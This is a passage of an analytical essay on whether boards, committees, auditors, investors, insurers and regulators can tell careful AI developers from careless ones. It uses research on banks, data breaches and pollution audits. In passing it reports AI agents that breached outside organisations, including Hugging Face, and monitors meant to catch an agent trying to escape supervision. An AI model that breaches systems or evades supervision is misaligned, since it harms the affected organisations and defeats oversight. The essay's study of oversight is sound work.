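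The RiskMetrics rating may have caused part of the confusion. *Rating the Ratings*, by Daines, Gow and Larcker, tested it and three competing ratings by comparing companies' 2005 ratings with what happened to those companies through 2007, including accounting corrections and shareholder lawsuits. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*, Larcker described correlations so small that they "did not appear to be useful". Gow told the rating firms' clients, "Don't pay for this stuff", according to Gwynne's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*. *Rating the Ratings* also found little or no relation between RiskMetrics' ratings and its own voting advice to shareholders.

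The test covered only two years, mostly before the crisis, so the ratings might have predicted better over a longer period. Still, the rating firms could learn from thousands of companies and frequent lawsuits, while the people who grade AI developers on safety have about a dozen companies and no catastrophes to learn from.

### Why companies with technology committees report more breaches

In cybersecurity, companies whose boards had a technology committee, which oversees the company's computer systems, were more likely to report a security breach than companies without one, according to *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018). The paper used signalling theory to study these committees and found that the link was weaker where the committee was older. Only about 10% of public companies had a technology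 committee, according to *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?* (Harrast and Swaney, 2019).

There are at least three explanations, which lead to different predictions. The committee may help the company detect breaches it would otherwise have missed. The company may have set up the committee because it was already having trouble, as Boeing did with its safety committee after the second 737 MAX crash. Or the company may know it is an easy target and use the committee to reassure people without changing much.

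| Explanation | Which comes first | What happens as the committee ages | Breaches that outsiders discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | The committee | Reports stay high unless prevention improves too | About as many as at similar companies |
| A response to trouble | The breach | Reports fall as the company repairs its weaknesses | More at first, then fewer |
| Symbolism | Either | Nothing changes | More than at similar companies, and still more years later |

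The link is weaker at older committees, which counts against the view that the committees are purely symbolic. This pattern is consistent with companies setting up a committee after trouble and then slowly repairing their systems. There is also some direct evidence that companies change their governance after trouble. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises research in which companies that had already suffered a breach were more likely to write technology oversight into their audit committee's duties.

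*Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, by Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, examined data breaches reported by American companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 2005 to 2013. Companies with a technology committee, or with a chief executive who had expertise in information technology, reported more breaches, which the paper interprets as a sign of better detection. Companies whose chief financial officer had the same expertise reported fewer, which it interprets as a sign of better prevention. Both interpretations may be right, but if more breaches and fewer breaches can both count in favor of expertise, no result could count against it.

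The finding about chief executives also changed. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, by the same researchers, used breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise had fewer breaches. Expert chief executives might have become better at prevention over time, or the first result might have been specific to the companies and years studied. Either way, an outsider who had used the earlier paper to interpret breach counts would have drawn the wrong conclusion a few years later.

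Higgs and colleagues found that share prices fell less after a breach by an outside attacker if the company had a technology committee. This is evidence that investors treated the committee as a good sign, but it doesn't establish that they were right to.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Outsiders can partly correct for differences in detection if two groups search for incidents separately. The overlap between their findings helps estimate how many incidents both groups missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second.

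Suppose a company's own monitors find 20 incidents in a year, while victims and outside researchers find 10. If 8 of those 10 are already on the company's list, the company seems to catch about 80% of its incidents, so the true total is about 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25. If only 2 of the 10 are on the list, the company seems to catch about 20%, and the true total is about 100, even though its monitors found the same number.

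The estimate is accurate only if the two searches are independent. But both groups will notice the biggest incidents most easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The company also has to publish enough detail for outsiders to match the two lists.

The same caution applies to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about their incidents in 2026, and they also appear to have had the most. Anthropic's count of known breached organisations rose from zero to three in July because it searched its records, with no change in how its models behaved.

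How each incident came to light is therefore evidence of how well the developer detects problems. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, which suggests that OpenAI's detection was weak. Anthropic found its three incidents itself, but late and only after a competitor's incident prompted it to look. Outsiders have found too few incidents for anyone to estimate how many any developer is missing.

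### Environmental committees and safety certificates

Outsiders can often measure the results of environmental governance because regulators collect data on pollution. *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho, 2013) examined whether companies' environmental governance improved their environmental performance or was symbolic, making them look committed without changing their operations. In a sample of companies from environmentally sensitive industries, the results mostly fitted the symbolic explanation.

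As with breaches, heavy polluters have more reason to set up an environmental committee, so a simple comparison could make a good committee look useless. But if these committees had large effects, the researchers would probably have found clearer evidence.

Outside pressure appears to influence whether a company takes its own governance structure seriously. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that held certificates under international management standards. All had met the formal requirements, but they chose how far to comply in practice, based partly on whether customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected if customers caught them. An outsider who saw only the certificates could not have told which companies followed the standards every day.

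Directors and managers can also watch a record that doesn't reflect the main danger, as happened at the oil company BP. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge the safety of its American refineries. Those rates count accidents such as falls, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion. BP's board had a safety and ethics committee when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people.

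### Authority predicts better than a committee

In these studies, simply having a committee predicts little. Risk committees made no detectable difference at the 372 banks Aebi and colleagues studied, and companies with technology committees had more reported breaches. The results on individual authority are more encouraging. Banks did better when the risk officer had high rank and pay or reported to the board. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research by Keys and others, which found that mortgage lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers made loans that defaulted less often.

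The evidence for reporting lines is thin because it comes from seven banks. None of this research measured what a bank spent on risk management or how many people worked on it, so the evidence for resources is indirect. The research used pay as a proxy for power. I would treat the pattern as a plausible guide to which questions to ask about a developer, not as a formula for scoring one.

Some of those questions have public answers. Listed American companies must disclose what their best-paid executives earn, and much of the banking index came from those disclosures. Anthropic is now a listed company, so outsiders will be able to see whether its best-paid executives include anyone whose main job is safety. But pay is a poorer guide to power at Anthropic than at a bank, because the founders' shareholdings are worth far more than any salary. It would be more informative to know whether the head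 of safety reports to the directors and who can dismiss her.

The banking results may also overstate how well governance structure signals control of risk, because the banks weren't using it to impress anyone. Two academics assembled the index from old filings, and no bank knew in 2005 that its risk officer's place in the pay table would be scored. If investors started to reward banks for a high score, a careless bank could spend a few million dollars to promote its risk officer and raise his pay, then ignore him as before. AI developers, by contrast, already know that investors, regulators and graders are looking at their governance.

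Investors did not consistently reward better risk management either. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with better risk management had higher share returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, but not in normal years.

### What banks and breaches have that AI lacks

The banking studies were possible because bad outcomes are common in banking. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 5% are 12 or 13 days. With 72 banks over 16 years, Ellul and Yerramilli had up to 14,500 bad days to study. They could also test whether banks with stronger risk management before the crisis did better during it. Researchers have no equivalent data for AI, because there is no daily price that falls when a model becomes more dangerous.

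A crisis that hit every bank at once also let researchers compare banks under the same stress. Frontier AI developers have had no comparable shock. Their incidents happened at different times and involved models of different ability, and some companies looked for incidents much harder than others.

There are also too few frontier AI developers for a statistical comparison of reporting lines. Even among 85 banks, only seven had a risk officer who reported to the board. A complete record of the developers' smaller incidents would still leave researchers comparing a few individual histories.

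Some of the banking evidence does seem relevant to dangers that are hard to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli quote Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve and now one of Anthropic's trustees, who said in 2008 that senior managers at some firms had not realised how exposed the firms were to risky mortgages. Banks with stronger risk management still came through the 2007–2008 financial crisis somewhat better, so a powerful risk officer may be useful even when nobody can measure the risk reliably. But the banks' losses came from borrowers failing to repay loans, which had happened before. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no outcomes to compare with developers' governance.

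## Why investors may not pay for catastrophic risk control

The argument's sixth premise, that investors have reason to act on a governance signal, is doubtful even if the signal is perfectly accurate. A powerful risk officer protects a bank's shareholders from bad loans, but controlling catastrophic AI risk mostly protects people who own no shares in the developer.

### What shareholders can lose

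Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A stronger governance structure would halve that chance and cost $20 billion a year in extra tests and delayed releases. The risk, harm and cost are invented. Suppose also that investors know and believe these figures.

The structure prevents an expected $50 billion of harm a year, so it is well worth its cost to society. But the shareholders can lose no more than the $1.5 trillion their shares are worth. Halving the risk saves them 0.5% of that, or $7.5 billion a year, which leaves them $12.5 billion a year worse off. If investors believed the signal, expected this loss to continue indefinitely and discounted future money at 10% a year, they would cut their valuation of the company by about $125 billion, or 8%, when it adopted the structure.

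Limited liability creates this gap. A company pays damages out of its own assets, and when those run out, its victims normally can't claim the shareholders' houses or savings. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people and companies that can't pay in full for the harm they might cause tend to take too little care. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since it would mostly cover losses they wouldn't have to pay anyway.

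Once the harm exceeds the company's value, shareholders have no financial reason to care how large it is. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would be worth nothing to them, because either amount would bankrupt the company. The $20 billion structure, which would halve the risk, would save them more than it cost only if the company were worth more than $4 trillion.

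### Investors who own a little of everything

Pension funds and index funds own shares in thousands of other companies, which a catastrophe would also damage. If the catastrophe in the example cut the value of shareholders' other investments by $2.5 trillion, halving the risk would save them another $12.5 billion a year, and they would break even on the structure. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the law professor Madison Condon similarly argued that a fund that owns the whole market can gain when an oil company cuts its emissions, even if the company's profits fall.

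This gives diversified investors a reason to vote for stronger governance, but much less reason to pay more for the developer's shares, because their other investments become safer whether or not they own those shares. They might pay a little extra for a share that is less likely to collapse when the rest of the market does. But even if they valued a dollar saved in a catastrophe twice as much as an ordinary dollar, the $7.5 billion would count as $15 billion, which is still less than the cost. They may also own shares in the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit when developers move fast.

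Extinction is different because no investment would pay anything afterwards. thezvi's point about Anthropic's shares and bonds applies to everything else an investor could buy. An investor might be choosing between a share that she expects to return 10% if humanity survives and a government bond that returns 4%. Both are worthless if humanity goes extinct, so she compares them only in the case where it survives, whether she puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 10%. An outsider therefore can't infer her estimate from the price she pays for one relative to the other.

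Fear of extinction might still affect interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expected to die soon would save less, which would push up long-term rates. But those rates reflect the whole economy, so investors couldn't use them to tell which developer had the better board.

### Anthropic's first week of trading

Anthropic's banks sold its shares at $83 each, above the initial range of $70 to $78, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, The National reported, or roughly $1.1 trillion counting only the shares already in issue. The shares opened 34% higher on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They later fell, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips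 Below IPO Price In Premarket* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

| Date in November 2026 | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | $83.00 in the offering | About 80 technologists, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless in a public statement |
| 19 | $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | The Nasdaq Composite share index fell more than 2% |
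| 23 | $87.64 at the close | Other AI shares rose after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive |
| 24 | $81.90 at the close | Three research firms published favourable reports on Anthropic |

The price fell 27% in four trading days while the trust, the founders' share and the safety committee stayed the same. In *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*, Roberts thought only investors' enthusiasm had changed during the first two days, when the company's value swung by half a trillion dollars. The wider market was also unsettled. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, noted in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026) that the Nasdaq had fallen nearly 6% in one day two weeks earlier.

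Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share's price with an event study. They subtract the market's movement that day from the share's movement and attribute the rest to the news. Suppose investors think a stronger safety committee is worth 2% of a share's price, and the share typically moves by 6% a day for unrelated reasons. Nobody could detect the committee's effect from one announcement. Averaging 36 similar announcements would reduce the unrelated movement to about 1%, and the 2% effect would start to become detectable. Investors already knew about Anthropic's governance when trading began, so an event study can't use the opening price to measure the effect of that governance.

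Comparing Anthropic with a similar company doesn't help much either. The next-largest listed public benefit corporation, the software company Veeva Systems, is about one-thirtieth of Anthropic's size, according to The Irish Times. Douglas Chia, a corporate governance adviser, told the newspaper that he couldn't really compare Anthropic's structure to anything else.

According to one report, Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers in the months before the listing. Few of their questions concerned the governance structure, which he considered a crucial asset. He thought the company would choose safety over making money, and that this might put some investors off.

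Underwood's experience suggests that governance wasn't these managers' main concern, but they may have had other reasons not to ask about it. They could read about the share classes in the prospectus, and they might have taken legal questions to a lawyer instead of an engineer. Even managers who cared about governance may have cared only about their own rights as shareholders.

### What analysts and lenders put a price on

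Some analysts did include governance in their assessments. In *Anthropic*, a June research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for "governance optionality", which made up 20% of its overall quality score. He expected the prospectus to move the governance score to between 5.5 and 8.5, which could lower the overall score by up to 0.5 points or raise it by up to 0.1. The main uncertainties were the company's legal form, the founders' control and the status of the trust. Rolfes assessed how these would affect shareholders' rights and the timing of the listing, not whether anyone could stop a dangerous release.

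Damodaran saw the structure as a reason to pay less. NDTV's *Ahead Of IPO, Top Valuation Guru Says Anthropic's Share Voting Structure Would* reports that he called it a "value discounter" because it entrenches the founders and makes shareholders one group of stakeholders among many. He later valued the company at $77 a share and described its governance as "designed in hell for shareholders" (Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*). He had lowered his estimate because he expected higher computing costs and a greater regulatory burden.

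Shares in a founder-controlled company could trade at a discount even if investors valued the safety that founder control provides. If investors thought founder control would save 3% of the company's value by preventing accidents but cost them 5% through lost revenue and weaker rights, the shares would trade 2% lower. An outsider who saw only the 2% discount might conclude that investors placed no value on safety.

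Most of the analysts who began covering Anthropic that week wrote about growth, citing the size of the market, sales to businesses and future profit margins. Their price targets ran from $120 to $155. Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* reported that Citizens, an investment bank, cited Claude's role in building its own successor. Anthropic's own risk report treats the automation of AI research as a source of catastrophic risk, so an analyst can recommend the shares for a reason that worries a safety team.

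The same article reported that the fund manager Cathie Wood saw an advantage in Anthropic keeping models in-house, because rivals get fewer chances to learn from them. If she is right, a careless developer might also withhold a model for the same reason, so withholding one is weaker evidence of care.

Lenders should in principle value safety more than shareholders do. They receive the same interest however fast the company grows, so they gain little from a rushed release and can still lose everything if it goes wrong. If there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would leave them with nothing, they need about one extra percentage point of interest to make up for the risk. Governance that halved the risk would be worth about half a point, or $22 million a year on a $4.4 billion loan.

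In a June deal to finance chips for Anthropic, the junior debt paid 8.5%, while the senior debt, which the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed, paid 5.75%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion*. The 2.75-point difference has to compensate lenders for every reason Anthropic might fail to repay, so it doesn't reveal how much they worried about a catastrophe.

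Lenders gave financial reasons for their caution. Kroll Bond Rating Agency rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade, and bond managers expected similar ratings from the larger agencies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) attributed this mainly to the company's spending commitments. A portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) also cited its short history and circular dealings with suppliers.

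Lenders, unlike buyers of ordinary shares, can write conditions into a loan. The interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line falls if the company's credit rating improves. A bank could offer a similar reduction to a developer that passed an outside safety audit.

Even if investors did price safety into Anthropic's shares, the company might not respond soon. Mint, summarising a Financial Times analysis, put Anthropic's financial reserves at around $250 billion after the listing and suggested that a weak share price may not change management's priorities. But the company has committed to spending about $900 billion, so it will probably need investors again.

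### Incidents and shareholder votes

The incidents and pauses of 2026 would suit an event study, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time. The National expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

The share prices of AI companies' listed backers are a poor substitute for the companies' own. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, a stake worth about $230 billion at the $852 billion valuation in Rolfes' note. If the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra had lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, Microsoft's stake would have lost about $11.5 billion, well under 1% of Microsoft's own value. Other news about Microsoft that day could have hidden the effect on its share price.

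Investors do react to some AI failures. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Investors were presumably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, not that Bard was dangerous. The same worry might also lead them to sell shares in a developer that delayed a model for safety reasons.

Shareholder votes are better evidence of what diversified investors want, since a fund can vote for a measure that lowers the developer's profits but protects the fund's other holdings. Proposals for reports on the risk of AI-generated misinformation received about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. A proposal for an AI committee of Amazon's board received about 10% in 2024.

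The vote totals at Alphabet and Meta understate outside shareholders' support because founders hold so many of the votes. The Business Times' *Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding* reported that Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, though he owns only 14% of the company. If he cast all his votes against the 2024 proposal, the 17% in favour made up about 44% of the remaining votes. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026.

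None of these results measures demand for control of catastrophic risk. An investor might support a report on misinformation because she fears a lawsuit, or oppose an AI committee because she thinks the existing directors already do its job.

Proxy advisers, which recommend how funds should vote, also start from shareholders' interests. Under its 2025 guidelines, Glass Lewis generally does not base recommendations on a company's AI oversight unless poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. Institutional Shareholder Services generally opposes directors at newly listed companies with unequal voting rights, unless those rights expire within seven years. The Council of Institutional Investors, the association that Glenn Davis directs, told The Irish Times that it would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure worked.

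### Insurers

Insurers can question a company before they insure it, and they lose money if they misjudge the answers. Many have responded to AI by limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, so a careful company can't earn a discount for its governance.

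One reason for the exclusions is that AI failures may happen at the same time. An insurer that covers 10,000 drivers can be confident that they won't all crash on the same day, but 10,000 businesses that use the same model might all suffer from the same fault. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

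Where insurers do offer cover, the policy limit caps their loss, just as limited liability caps the shareholders'. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although another of its sources put the figure much lower. With a limit of $300 million, halving a 1% chance of catastrophe saves the insurer an expected $1.5 million a year. The insurer could sensibly reduce the premium by no more than that, which is far less than the $20 billion cost of the structure in the example.

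Some insurers reward good controls over smaller risks. Armilla, which began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, assesses a customer's AI model before insuring it and pays if the model later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These products are for businesses worried about problems such as wrong answers and leaked data.

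Insurers in older markets have judged companies on more than formal structure. For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell insurance against lawsuits over directors' conduct. The underwriters said a company's culture and its managers' character mattered more to them than the formal features that academics usually study. In the American nuclear industry, the plant owners' mutual insurer considers safety ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant. An insurer would need similar access to frontier AI developers before it could reward their safety practices as well as their documents.

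### The case that investors care anyway

Investors may pay to prevent a $15 billion accident even if they would never pay to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways safety failures can hurt investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and loss of trust among business customers. If the $20 billion structure also prevented one $15 billion accident a year, it would save shareholders $22.5 billion in total. Shareholders would then support it, and everyone else would get the lower risk of catastrophe at no extra cost.

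Anthropic has much to lose from an accident of this size. Its five largest customers provide 25% of its revenue, according to *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026). At the third quarter's revenue rate, losing one of the five would cost Anthropic an average of about $3.4 billion a year. Several could leave at once after an incident if they feared that the same model would damage their own systems.

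BP lost about half its market value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion and eventually paid more than $65 billion. Its shareholders bore these losses because the company was rich enough to pay. A frontier developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay for a disaster many times larger, so limited liability weakens its shareholders' interest in safety only for the very worst outcomes.

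I think this is a strong argument that investors should care about governance, but the only safeguards it gives them a reason to fund are those that also prevent accidents they would have to pay for. Shareholders have reason to fund monitors that stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files, and those monitors may also catch an agent trying to escape supervision. Filters that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon prevent few everyday losses, and they can annoy customers by blocking legitimate research. Shareholders have even less reason to support months of extra tests on an internal model that no customer will use, unless they fear another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

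Developers can also lose customers over their safety commitments. The Business Times reported that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, a label it usually reserves for companies tied to hostile governments. A California judge called the action unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. The newspaper said the founders' control allowed Dario Amodei to refuse the Pentagon, and noted that the new shareholders would inherit the dispute without having voted on it.

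The law could make shareholders pay for more of the risk before any catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become an uninsurable disaster. If one such incident in 1,000 would have caused $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion per incident, which a large developer could pay. Its shareholders would then gain from governance that made those incidents rarer or less likely to escalate. But courts would have to estimate the probability of escalation, and nobody yet knows how to do that for most AI incidents.

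## How regulators use governance as evidence

A regulator responsible for public safety counts all of the harm in the previous example, so she has a motive to welcome the $20 billion structure that shareholders had reason to reject. But the sixth premise also requires the means to act on a signal, and in the United States those means are weak. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new one that set up government reviews of frontier models before release, but these reviews are voluntary, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models, but people in the industry doubt that it has the expertise or money to do so properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*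 (2026).

An official who can't examine the models may examine the company's governance instead. How much she can rely on it depends on what she has to decide. Suppose clearing a careless developer's model costs the public an expected $100 billion, while needlessly delaying a careful developer's model costs $5 billion. She should clear a model only if she is more than 95% sure the developer is careful. If she starts at 50%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. The strict committee in the earlier example had a ratio of 6, which raised her confidence only to 86%.

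A governance signal too weak to justify a release can still help a regulator with few inspectors decide which companies to inspect first, as long as she doesn't treat a good score as a reason never to visit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. They estimated that inspections of plants the officials had picked reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

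### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of checks that the two-page document asks of companies with frontier models:

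1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
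4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer could help with the third premise, because it gives directors a source of information other than management. An outside auditor who had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on some tests could have told the committee directly.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says the government might later turn the measures into law. The accord also leaves important choices to the companies. Business Standard noted that it names no common auditor or single testing method.

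Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA quoted the White House's account of what the companies plan to do.

| Planned date | What the companies plan to do | The White House's verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
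| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim" |

The auditors would start work a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have to judge the controls by their own criteria or help the company write its own. The wording is weakest for the board committee, the only layer with any authority over management. A company that misses a deadline will not have broken any law. At Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the chief executive controls the election of directors, so a committee there can be independent only as long as he allows it.

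In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a second voluntary pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and nobody has settled how to enforce the pledge, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

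### When every company has a committee

If all six companies carry out the accord, each will have an independent committee, an internal team and an outside auditor, so no one will be able to use these structures to distinguish between the companies.

A law that makes a structure compulsory has the same effect on a larger scale. In the strict committee example, 60 of 100 careful developers and 10 of 100 careless ones had the committee before the law. Afterwards all 200 have it, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1, and an outsider who thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful has no reason to change her estimate when she sees a committee. She also can no longer use a missing committee to decide whom to inspect. Before the law, 90 of the 130 developers without one were careless, so 69% of inspections aimed at that group would have reached a careless developer, compared with 50%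 of inspections spread across all 200 developers after the law.

The law may be worth having anyway. If a compulsory committee cuts a careless developer's yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5%, most of the public benefit comes from the 90 careless developers that would never have set one up voluntarily. A regulator should usually favor the law, since she cares more about preventing harm than about ranking companies. Investors who used the committee to pick careful developers will need another method.

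That method has to rely on features that still differ between companies. Two committees can both satisfy the accord even if one has the power to stop a training run and the other can only ask for a report. Similarly, one auditor may be allowed to read the monitoring logs and publish without permission, while another sees a slide presentation and reports in private. If half of careful developers and a tenth of careless ones let their auditor publish freely, that right has a likelihood ratio of 5 and would raise an outsider's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to 83%.

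The auditors' findings also vary, but they are harder to interpret, because a long list can mean that the company is badly run or that the auditor was thorough. Regulators can learn more from how quickly the company fixed each problem and how the committee used its powers, such as which releases it delayed and what it asked for first.

Failing to meet the common standard also becomes more informative. If 2% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones miss a deadline that everybody accepted, a missed deadline lowers the estimated probability that a company is careful from 50% to 9%. The accord's dates are therefore useful to outsiders even though nobody can enforce them, as long as somebody reports which companies met them.

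Lawmakers can preserve some of this information by requiring companies to publish how their governance differs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance. A further rule could require them to report how often the committee met, which documents it received and how many releases it delayed. Companies could still hold meetings for show, but these reports would make it hard to hide that a committee met only twice in a year of repeated incidents.

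### Structures for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many formal structures exist because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it get money and support. If following a structure strictly would get in the way of the work, the organisation can keep the structure and let staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers needn't be cynical to do this, since they may sincerely believe that a respectable company has such structures.

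Lauren Edelman applied this idea to American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers unsure how to show that they complied, so they set up grievance procedures, written policies and equal opportunity offices. Edelman argued that courts gradually came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, which let employers shape the meaning of the law meant to govern them.

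Edelman and colleagues (2011) tested the argument in *When Organizations Rule*. They coded how judges treated such structures in a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. A judge might only mention a grievance procedure, treat it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, or defer to it, accepting its existence without asking whether it worked. Deference grew over the period and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the organisation that they couldn't observe directly.

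That last result should worry AI regulators, because control of catastrophic risk is about as hard to observe as anything they might rule on. The study can't establish how often the judges were wrong, since some of the procedures they deferred to may have worked well. But a regulator who accepts the existence of a safety committee as proof of compliance would be making the same inference as the judges. Developers would also learn from the regulator's decisions which features are enough, and later committees would have those features and perhaps little else.

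*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) offers a good reply to this pessimism. It combined federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted various diversity measures. Training and managers' performance evaluations had little effect on the share of women and Black people in management. Committees, dedicated staff and plans that made particular people responsible for results had the largest effects, and the other measures worked better where these existed. The committees made a difference even though many of the employers probably adopted them partly for appearance's sake.

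A ceremonial rule can also gain force when someone starts taking it seriously. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an American primary school where teachers had long ignored official accountability demands. When a new principal enforced them, the teachers, who were used to running their own classrooms, revolted. An AI safety committee set up to please the White House could similarly gain real power if one stubborn member starts asking for test logs and the company finds it embarrassing to refuse. Regulators can make this more likely by giving the committee duties that its members must sign for by name.

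### Who pays the checker

A regulator doesn't have to infer a company's conduct from its governance structure if someone can check that conduct. But the regulator then has to trust whoever does the checking.

Credit ratings show the risk of letting companies pay for their own assessments. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two large agencies when only one charged borrowers. Moody's began doing so in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. During that period, Moody's gave higher ratings on average to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The mortgage crisis showed how unreliable ratings could be. The American commission that investigated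 it reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

The best evidence that a different arrangement can fix this comes from a randomised experiment, also in Gujarat. Factories there had to have their pollution measured every year by outside auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported the results of randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, the state allocated the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned a bonus.

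Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

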